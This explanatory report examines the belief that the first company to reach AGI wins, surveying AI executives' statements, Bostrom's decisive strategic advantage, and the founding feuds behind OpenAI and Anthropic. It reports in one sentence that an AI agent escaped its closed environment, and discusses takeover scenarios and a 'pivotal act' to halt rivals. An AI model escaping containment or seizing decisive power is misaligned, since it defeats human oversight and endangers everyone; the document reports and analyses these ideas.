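# The belief that the first company to reach AGI wins, and how it drives the AI race

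## What it means to win the race to AGI

Many people in the AI industry believe that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain a lead that no other company can close. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches or beats people at most of the thinking work they do for pay. In the strongest form of this belief, coming second is worth nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the race mathematically this way, with a payoff of approximately zero for whoever arrives second. If that is right, a company that finishes even a few months late has wasted the billions it spent, so rushing can seem sensible. But companies are taking serious risks for a lead they won't get if the belief is wrong.

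As of December 2026, there are five main contenders outside China. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Sacra estimates in its company profile *Anthropic* that the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Google has Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build their own models. xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX in February (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with all five.

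### Where the finish line is

People disagree about what counts as AGI. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set a much higher bar in *Against racing to AGI*, where AGI must be at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A system that could do nearly every office job but no original physics might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet theirs.

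Some people think we have already reached AGI. According to Curi and colleagues, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a few researchers agree, though many others think AGI is still some years away.

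The race continued despite all this, which suggests that AGI was never quite the finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a definite end state, which competition over GDP, for example, lacks. The only end state they find for AI is a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. A company that built AGI by one definition would gain very little from being first if its rivals did the same a few weeks later.

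The main reason to expect more than that is what might come after AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice. The statistician I. J. Good described a route to it in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still. People now call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it happens very fast.

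The first company to automate AI research would extend its lead over its rivals. Suppose one company automates its research six months before anyone else, and the work then goes ten times as fast. By the time a rival automates, the leader has done research that would have taken five years at the old pace. These numbers are invented, but the process has at least begun. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern".

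### Decisive advantage, from Bostrom onward

The largest prize anyone has in mind is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". He meant this literally. The holder could set up a singleton, which his paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* defines as a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the top. A singleton might be a dictatorship or a world government that a great many people steer together.

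Whether anyone could get that far depends a good deal on how fast AI improves. When Bostrom was writing, some prominent thinkers about AI expected it to take the form of explicit programs, which might go from human level to superintelligence within hours or weeks. The first project to take off that fast would have no close rivals. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that because today's models take so long to train, takeoff would likely take months or years at the fastest. Several companies could then be taking off at the same time, with none far ahead.

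In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output if it became 10,000 times as productive. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

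Bostrom's readers often cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had the bomb and the means to deliver it, and one participant in the discussion thought the country could have dominated the world. Katja Grace replied that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard to dominate the world. An AI company seems much more like that small group than like the United States.

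The bomb also shows that a country can have an advantage without using it. According to pimpale, several American hawks wanted a preventive war while the Soviet Union could not strike back, but President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. Bostrom's term covers only having the advantage, while pimpale would rather include willingness to use it, arguing that a weapon nobody would ever fire can hardly be decisive. Human reluctance may be a poor guide to what an AI would do, however. People hesitate to stake everything they have on even odds, but Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains Bostrom's view that many such restraints would not apply to an artificial system.

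A company might also gain a permanent lead without weapons. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses the title phrase for an economic lead that reinforces itself. Better AI leads to wider use, which brings in the experience and money needed to build still better AI, until the follower has no realistic way of catching up. An ordinary first-mover advantage is much weaker. It is any benefit a company gets from being first, and it may not last. OpenAI had one with ChatGPT, but by May 2026 it was trying to catch up with Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

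The other extreme is commoditization, where rival products become interchangeable, buyers choose on price, and profits fall for every seller, including the first. One of the two views of AGI that Sytsma contrasts leads toward this outcome. In that view, rivals invest and imitate, early advantages wear away, and the only real uncertainty is how long that takes.

### Profits, power and custody

People who say that the first company wins can mean quite different things by it.

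In the commercial version of the belief, the winner takes most of the profits. Keep the Future Human, an essay against building AGI, argues that AGI could replace workers one for one. Labor costs make up a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion, and even a small share of that is trillions of dollars a year. But a huge market does not guarantee that one company gets most of the profits. If two companies offer AI workers of the same quality, and an extra one costs almost nothing to run, each will undercut the other until customers get most of the gain. So the commercial version also depends on nobody else being able to offer the same thing for a long time.

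In the strategic version, the winner gets power over its rivals and perhaps over states. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, warned that power could end up with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence". He preferred to put AI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* observed that his picture did not include many competing providers. Governments have their own strategic version. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

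In the custodial version, whoever is first decides whether AGI turns out well for everyone, so a careful group has to get there before a careless one. Bostrom imagines a finished system that needs six more months of work to make it controllable. In a tight race, the team that stops to do this work may give up the lead to a less careful developer, and with it any influence over what happens next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, went further with the idea of a "pivotal act", in which developers use an AI that does what they intend, and have it halt every competing project before one of them goes wrong.

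Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write about countries, distinguish the moral argument for racing from the argument from self-interest. Anyone who thinks a country morally ought to race has to think that its victory would be much better for the world than a rival's. The same applies to a company, which also has an interest in believing this about itself.

One version of the belief can be true without the others. Executives might expect AI models to become commodities, with thin profits for every company, and still fear that a rival could use a more capable system in its own laboratory against networks or governments. A company might also make monopoly profits from AI and remain subject to courts, taxes and police like any other firm. Someone who cares nothing for profit could race hardest of all if they think a careless rival would get everyone killed. An argument against one version may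 therefore not refute the others, so evidence that AI is a low-margin business would not reassure someone worried about power.

### From the belief to the race

Someone could believe that the first company to reach AGI wins and still see no reason to rush. The belief leads to a race through three connected steps, which depend on what people expect, whether or not they are right. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the accuracy of the claims about AGI "somewhat beside the point" as long as the key decision-makers believe them.

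The race starts with an expected gap between the value of first and second place. If first place is worth a trillion dollars and second place nine hundred billion, a company loses little by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between countries, represents this gap as the "winner's advantage", a number from 0, where the winner gains nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. Tan in effect assumes a value very close to 1.

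For the belief to drive a race, people must also think that going faster changes who is first. A company two years behind may gain nothing by speeding up, and a company two years ahead doesn't need to. Speeding up helps most when the field is close and nobody knows how capable a system has to be to win. There must also be a rival to race against, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing. The other three are that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, and that it matters enormously who gets that advantage.

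The last feature of a race is a willingness to give up caution for speed, which separates racing from ordinary competition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats safety as reducing capability, because checks and staged releases slow a project down. In its model, each side can either pause, with maximum safety, or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

Real companies have more options than that, and competition does not always make them less safe. Safety is hard to separate from product quality, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives reason to expect fierce competition to make companies spend more on preventing many types of accident. It also argues that AI companies neglect forward-looking research on rare catastrophes. This neglect matters for the custodial version, which is about catastrophe.

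Events in the autumn of 2026 provide evidence both for and against this last link. Early in September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Later that month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its closed environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). So OpenAI's leaders thought that speed mattered but still chose caution for a while. In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading laboratories accept shared limits, so that the careful ones would not fall behind. They did not say who would check compliance.

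## What the heads of AI companies have said about the prize

Few heads of AI companies have said outright that the first company to reach AGI will win for good. Many more have said that arriving late would be a disaster, or that the wrong country must not reach AGI first. Their statements also vary with the audience, and some of the boldest come from private documents and meetings that journalists revealed.

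### Anthropic and Dario Amodei

The best-known claim about an uncatchable lead comes from a slide deck that Anthropic showed investors in early 2023, during its Series C fundraising round. TechCrunch, which obtained the deck, reported in April 2023 that Anthropic expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The newsletter Newcomer, which also obtained the deck, quoted Anthropic's hope of being a "tutor, coach, or therapist for anyone in the world" within three years.

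This is the commercial version of the belief, but with more than one winner, since Anthropic wrote of "companies". It isn't clear who Anthropic meant by "anyone". It may only have meant that newcomers would struggle to join the leaders, in which case Anthropic could have kept pace with OpenAI without ever pulling ahead. But a company trying to raise billions has little reason to tell investors that it will only match its rival, and most of them would probably have taken "anyone" to include OpenAI. The models that the prediction was about now exist, so it can be checked, unlike most predictions about AGI.

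Amodei made a more careful claim in a January 2025 essay on export controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivaled some of the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. He argued that if it did, the United States and its allies might for a while be the only ones with AI smarter than almost all humans. Because AI can help build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This strategic version of the belief relies on the mechanism I. J. Good described, but the winner is an alliance of countries, and Amodei offered it only as a possibility.

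A year later, Amodei wrote about the prize as a danger in itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he set out to map the risks of powerful AI and start a "battle plan" against them. He published the essay on January 26, 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. According to Quartz, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates working together at machine speed. He thought the trillions of dollars at stake were a trap, because AI is such a "glittering prize" that people find it very hard to restrain. He also named AI companies among those who might misuse this power, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. The essay combines the commercial and strategic versions of the prize, and Amodei treats both as reasons to worry.

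Amodei doesn't expect one company to take the whole market. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he compared AI to cloud computing, where a few large firms compete and the cost of entry keeps others out. He had earlier mocked rivals' spending in an interview with Fortune, asking, "Can you buy so many data centers that you over-leverage yourself?" and adding that some people were trying. Someone who believed the first company to reach AGI would get everything would have trouble calling any amount of spending too much, unless it bankrupted the company before it got there.

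### The Anthropic prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. After reading it closely, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan is "closing the loop". He writes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this, but he is paraphrasing, and the filing's own wording may be more cautious.

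Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, for a future stage at which AI agents could build and train models. In its timeline of the earlier stages, people wrote all the code until 2023, then chatbots supplied snippets, then agents wrote whole files, and now agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

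If Mowshowitz is right about the filing, Anthropic told investors that closing the loop is necessary to keep up. Closing the loop might not be enough to win, since rivals might do it at about the same time. Anthropic's claim is commercial, like the one in its 2023 deck, but the deck was about the leaders pulling away. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders, and it wrote about falling behind.

In the filing, Anthropic also warns that AI "has the potential to concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Anthropic listed this as a risk to society, not as a possible gain for shareholders. It also told shareholders that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so the company thinks AI has already begun to contribute to its own development.

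A week later Anthropic amended the filing to say it expected that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The amendment put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. In the third quarter the company spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. This was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic needs computers to serve its existing customers, so fear of rivals can't be the whole explanation, but it was clearly willing to pay a lot to avoid waiting.

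Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its own range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on November 19. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, called it the largest initial public offering in history. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company had also been talking about a potential market of $30 trillion, but a buyer could pay $83 a share without believing that a single company would capture that whole market.

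### Amodei on slowing down

During the same months, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, had proved that AI models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He was again making the strategic version of the claim, this time about models that already existed. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that month that it would support a pause if several well-funded laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

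In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He also defended having built them at all, arguing that holding back "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He thinks building too fast is reckless, and described Anthropic's approach as a middle way, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and pushes the others to compete on safety. That only works if the careful company stays near the front, though it doesn't have to be first.

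In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei starts from a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and argues that how each of them builds it matters enormously. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that the first company to reach AGI wins, because then only the winner's choices would matter.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own, but the rest of the plan has to apply to the whole industry. Karpf, who is skeptical of letting the industry regulate itself, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, and two of his rivals, Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably.

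### Sam Altman

Altman said at an event held by the newsletter StrictlyVC in May 2019 that if OpenAI built AGI, it could perhaps "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The light cone is everything that something starting from here could ever reach, even at the speed of light. He was explaining why OpenAI had limited its investors' returns, since he didn't think one group of investors should own all that value.

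In a July 2024 opinion article for The Washington Post, Altman addressed a political audience and wrote about countries. He asked who would control the future of AI and said there were only two possible answers, the United States with its allies or authoritarian governments. This is mainly the strategic version, with some of the custodial version, because he assumed that a democratic lead would spread the benefits more widely.

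Altman has been more modest about OpenAI's own position. When Reddit users asked him about DeepSeek in January 2025, he said OpenAI would keep producing better models but would have a smaller lead than in previous years. If leads shrink as the technology improves, the runaway advantage either isn't coming or hasn't started yet, and Altman didn't say which he believed.

In April 2026, he wrote on his personal blog that the idea of "being the one to control AGI", rather than AGI itself, was like the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. He said this idea makes people do crazy things, and thought it explained much of the drama between AI companies. As in *Our principles*, he proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring.

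Altman's post matters as testimony because he has known most of the people in this section for years. He thinks a desire to control AGI has driven much of what they did. But he is also one of the people he was describing, and his account of his rivals' motives is second-hand.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in a February 2025 memo that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". The memo, which The New York Times made public, was addressed to the staff who work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Brin thought Google could win if people worked harder, and suggested 60 hours a week as the most productive amount. He didn't say what the winner would get. The word "final" implies that losers won't have another chance, which puts the memo closest to the commercial version, but Brin was trying to get people into the office on weekdays and may not have chosen the word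 very carefully.

Two months earlier, in December 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told employees that a company doesn't always have to be first, as long as it executes well and has the best product, according to a recording reported by CNBC. He still thought the stakes were high. Both men urged Google's employees to move faster, but Pichai did so without claiming that the first company to reach AGI would win.

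Mark Zuckerberg has given the fullest argument about the risk of being late. On the technology podcast *Access* in September 2025, he said it would be very unfortunate if Meta ended up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars", but that he saw more risk in spending too little. In his example, a company that builds its data centers on the assumption that superintelligence is five years away will be out of position if it arrives in three, and will miss out on what he expects to be the most important technology in history. If the company assumes three years and superintelligence takes five, it has some expensive data centers two years early.

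This is a commercial argument, and it holds even without a single winner, as long as latecomers lose much more than early builders waste. It also fits Meta better than most companies, because Meta's advertising profits would let it survive a mistake of that size.

Zuckerberg had been much calmer the year before. In a public letter in July 2024, he defended Meta's release of open-weight models, telling developers that he expected AI development to stay very competitive, so giving away any one model would not give away a massive advantage. A year later, he thought it might be reasonable to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to avoid being late. Both statements could be true, since a lead in superintelligence may be worth far more than a lead in one generation of chatbots.

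Elon Musk has expressed all three versions at different times. In the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* he warned that if one company or a small group of people developed "godlike digital superintelligence", they could take over the world. Of the statements here, this is the closest to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Musk expressed the custodial version when he introduced xAI in July 2023. He said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He gave the commercial version in December 2025, according to Business Insider, which cited people who heard him tell xAI's staff that the company would come out ahead of its competitors if it could survive the next two or three years.

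### Masayoshi Son and Ilya Sutskever

Masayoshi Son runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers. He told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted SoftBank to become the biggest provider of platforms for artificial superintelligence within ten years. Reuters reported that he compared this to the positions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and used the phrase "winner takes all". No one else in this record has stated the commercial version of this belief so directly. The belief is less risky for Son than for the head of a laboratory, because he only needs to own a large enough part of the company that builds the winning model.

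Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024, and started Safe Superintelligence, takes nearly the opposite view. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he expected the market to work much as it does now. When one company makes an advance, others scramble to produce something similar, and competition pushes prices down. He also thought several very powerful systems would probably appear at around the same time, with different companies specializing in different kinds of work. His company's plan might suggest a belief that only the first superintelligence matters, since it announced that it would make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and stay out of ordinary commercial competition until then.

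Sutskever cares what the first few such systems are like, and he hoped they would care about sentient life. So he holds a form of the custodial version of the belief while rejecting the commercial one. He had also become less sure of his company's plan, and said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually so that people can see what it does.

### London and Paris

In a June 2025 interview with Wired, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, treated it as an open question whether a small lead in reaching AGI would be decisive. If AGI could quickly improve its own code, he said, the lead might grow until nobody could close it. But being slightly ahead would matter much less if progress came in smaller steps or the physical world slowed it down.

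Hassabis disagrees with the Americans mainly about what to do. On stage with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace would give society time to get things right, but that it would require coordination. Amodei replied that he would also like more time, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and no one could enforce a deal with them. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the race would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could reach an agreement.

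Amodei and Hassabis agree on a good deal, and neither said that his company had to beat the other's. They disagree about whether the laboratories can slow down before anyone has dealt with China. Hassabis is more hopeful about cooperation and has long wanted an international research body for AGI, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN. By September, Amodei had moved somewhat toward Hassabis's view.

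Arthur Mensch, who heads the French company Mistral, doesn't think the AI race has a finish line. "The whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God," he told The New York Times in April 2024, adding that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. He sees AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, and thinks the danger for Europe is dependence on a few American suppliers. In 2025 he argued that countries without their own AI systems would see money flow out to the countries that had them. His worry about who gets the profits doesn't depend on anyone being first, because a country that builds a good system late still keeps its money at home.

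Mensch's view also suits his business. Mistral has far less money than OpenAI or Google and made its name with open-weight models, so it does best if models are roughly interchangeable and customers care about price and control. Satya Nadella, who runs the much richer Microsoft, has reached a similar view, which suggests that it isn't only a consolation for companies that are behind.

### Who believes what

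Of the three versions, the commercial one has the fewest committed believers in its pure form. Son comes closest to believing it now, and Altman came close in 2019. Anthropic predicted a group of winners in its deck. Amodei now expects a handful of large competitors, Sutskever expects imitation and falling prices, and Mensch denies that there is a finish line. Zuckerberg makes the weaker claim that a company can fall too far behind to recover, and so does Anthropic in its prospectus, if Mowshowitz has read it correctly.

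The strategic version is more common, but the winner is usually a country rather than a company. Amodei and Altman have both presented it as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, in writing meant to influence American policy. Musk was unusual in saying, in 2018, that a single company could take over the world. Amodei has since named AI companies as a risk of the same kind. Neither Musk nor Amodei said his own company should try to do this.

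Amodei, Musk and Sutskever, who each run a company they founded after leaving OpenAI, have all expressed the custodial version. They also tend to think the technology is dangerous, and two of them have said they would slow its development if others did too.

Most of these leaders may still feel pressure to race. If three or four companies will share the market and the rest will get very little, a company that isn't sure of its place has almost as much reason to hurry as if there were only one winner. Amodei expects several companies to succeed and has called for all of them to slow down, but he has also committed $895 billion to making sure that Anthropic is one of those that succeed.

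## Fear of a rival in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

Several companies in the AI race exist because their founders feared who might win it. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't want Google to reach AGI first. Amodei, Musk and Sutskever each left OpenAI and later started their own companies. All of them hoped to make AGI safer, and each new company gave the existing ones another rival to worry about.

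### OpenAI against Google

In 2015 the leading company in the race to AGI was DeepMind, Hassabis's London laboratory, which Google had bought the year before. On May 25 Altman, who was then running the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". His message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence.

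Altman argued in about three sentences that nobody could stop AGI from being built and that his own group should therefore build it. Founders of later companies have reasoned in much the same way. But even if AGI is bound to arrive, a new competitor may change when it arrives and how many companies rush to build it.

By June Altman had a plan to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. The plan was meant to keep AGI out of too few hands, but five men from the technology industry would decide what was good for the world when that wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology entrepreneurs, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

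Musk's reasons were partly personal. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI began with an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers his own species, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said Page was unconcerned that AI might wipe out humanity. In an email that Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists among the trial exhibits, Musk suggested naming the new laboratory Freemind, to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". A decade later, Altman also used the image of the ring to explain why people in AI behave so badly.

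Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. But OpenAI was competing with Google before it had announced itself. Musk insisted on advertising $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On December 11, 2015, two hours before the announcement, Altman told him that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

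Within a month, an outsider warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Sutskever wrote to Musk and the others that this could be true if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. An unscrupulous person with enough hardware could then use OpenAI's published work to build something dangerous. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI. Musk replied "Yup" to the email, which also said that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing the science was useful for recruiting in the meantime.

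In March 2016 Brockman drafted a defense of OpenAI for a fact checker at Wired. He wrote that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. This is probably the strongest argument for adding a competitor to the race. But the argument holds only if no developer gets far ahead, and Altman had pitched OpenAI as a way to build the first general AI.

### An "AGI dictatorship"

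Keeping up with Google soon cost more than the founders could raise from donors. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that the smallest computer cluster that could compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. The next month he asked to go from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion, while Anthropic's current purchase commitments and leases are about ninety times that amount.

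In December 2016, Musk wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that setting up OpenAI as a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because DeepMind was moving very fast and OpenAI lacked urgency. By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but couldn't agree on who would control it.

According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Messages from the time mostly support this. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, wrote that he seemed fairly fixed on owning 50 to 60%. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly, and that he would end up with about a quarter of the influence on a 16-person board. So he may not have wanted absolute control forever, but his co-founders had no guarantee that he would give it up.

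On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they hadn't raised their concerns earlier because they were afraid to, and partly because they were thinking about their own financial returns. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for that reason thought it was a bad idea to set up a company where Musk could become a dictator. They told Altman they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

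Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. The next day Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In less than two years, people who didn't trust Google with AGI had come to distrust each other with it too.

They had little evidence against Hassabis. In February 2018 Zilis texted Musk that slowing Hassabis down was the only clearly good action she could see, and Musk doubted he could. That July she passed on a rumor, heard from Altman and another friend, that some of Hassabis's inner group met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they didn't trust him not to spy on them. This was gossip among competitors, and Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes Hassabis as more focused on curing diseases and scientific discovery. Still, Google had far more money and computers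 than anyone else, so someone could reasonably fear its lead without thinking badly of Hassabis.

Musk helped start OpenAI because he feared Google, and he gave up on it for the same reason. In January 2018 he told the others that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, added that OpenAI might be making things worse, because it was publishing research that Google could copy and use at a much larger scale. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could pay for it. Musk agreed, and left the board in February.

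In December Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year. He added that humanity's future was in the hands of "Demis", a name OpenAI blacked out when it published the email. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reported that the trial exhibits revealed the name.

Altman set out to raise billions of dollars for OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment, with a cap on investors' returns, and it then raised money from Microsoft. Altman told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI couldn't match DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them. OpenAI had come to depend on one giant technology company in its effort to stop another from controlling AGI. By May 2023 Musk was worried that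 Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI", according to Field.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

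Altman told the jury that during the 2017 quarrel Musk had promised to keep control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that maybe he should pass it to his children. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake had "just felt aggressive to me". Brockman recalled Musk talking about Hassabis "many, many times" in the early years.

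All of these witnesses had reasons to make Musk look bad. He was suing two of them, and he runs a competing company. The emails are better evidence, because the founders wrote them before anyone knew who would get rich. They also show that in 2017 Musk was willing to abandon the nonprofit as long as he was in charge, which makes it harder to believe his account that he defended it while the others wanted to abandon it for money.

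Money was certainly involved by 2026, when Brockman acknowledged that his stake in OpenAI might be worth more than $20 billion, perhaps closer to $30 billion. In January 2018, he had told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". After Altman's first day on the stand, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that the testimony showed how hard it was for any AI leader to claim the moral high ground.

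The jury also heard the belief behind the dispute from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said, "Whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage," as quoted in The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept arguments about human extinction out of the case, but she told the lawyers she suspected that a number of people didn't want to put the future of humanity in Musk's hands.

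On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They served only as advisers, but the judge accepted their verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline and never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would encourage people "to loot charities".

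### Why Amodei's group left

By 2020 OpenAI had built GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, and its staff had begun to distrust its leaders. Amodei, who ran research there, left at the end of that year and started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Seven of the founders were former OpenAI leaders, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

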